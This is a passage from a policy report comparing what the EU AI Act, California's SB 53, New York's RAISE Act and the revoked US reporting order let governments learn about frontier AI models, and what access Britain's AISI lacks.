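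The United States briefly had a legal way to get some of these figures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to describe how they protected the model and its weights, and give the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

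In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. NIST continued to run the testing centre, but the reporting duty depended on the order and ended with it. This was a serious loss for monitoring because the reports would have covered planned training runs as well as finished models, much like the voluntary reports that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed for Britain.

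Federal policy moved back slightly on 9 October 2026, when the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Incident reports are useful to both testers and monitors, but they arrive after something has gone wrong and don't cover how much compute the next model will use.

### What the laws let governments see

The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that impose duties on developers. The table compares what each government receives from developers and whether it may examine a model directly.

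| Law | Main coverage | What the government or public receives | Power to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Notice of models over the threshold, technical documents on request, reports of serious incidents | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports within 15 days | No |
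| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, also with a $500 million revenue test | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No |

The European law gives a government the most access. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs well ahead, the notice can arrive before the model is finished. The Commission can also ask for technical documents, which must include the compute used in training. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code as well as the finished service. It has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

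Even so, the Act would probably not have helped anyone in Europe test Mythos 5.1 in September, because it applies to models that developers place on the European market and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The law gives officials much more power over products sold in Europe than over models that companies do not offer there.

California's SB 53 goes further in one respect. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. Tests before release miss this internal use. But the state gets only the developer's conclusions, with no right to run tests or see the evidence, and the law does not require companies to report how much compute they own or plan to use. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by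 Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York mainly adds faster reporting. Its 72-hour deadline gives officials a chance to warn others during an attack, whereas California's usual 15-day deadline mainly helps them learn from it afterwards. California does require notice within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

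Both state laws depend on revenue and compute thresholds, so they might not cover a capable model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, for example, would fall below a limit of 10^26 operations if it were applied to each model separately. The European compute threshold is ten times lower.

AISI has no right to any of these reports. It can read what companies publish and ask the European Commission, a fellow member of the international network, to share what it learns, as far as confidentiality rules allow. The institute has not asked for powers of its own. In the October post, it said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers and hoped agreed good practice would later become formal technical standards.

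The committee's MPs wanted further measures, including mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous deployment. They are also gathering evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could promote when it leads the G20 in 2027. A convention might give British testers the access to American and Chinese models that Parliament cannot secure alone, but only if the American and Chinese governments agreed to it.
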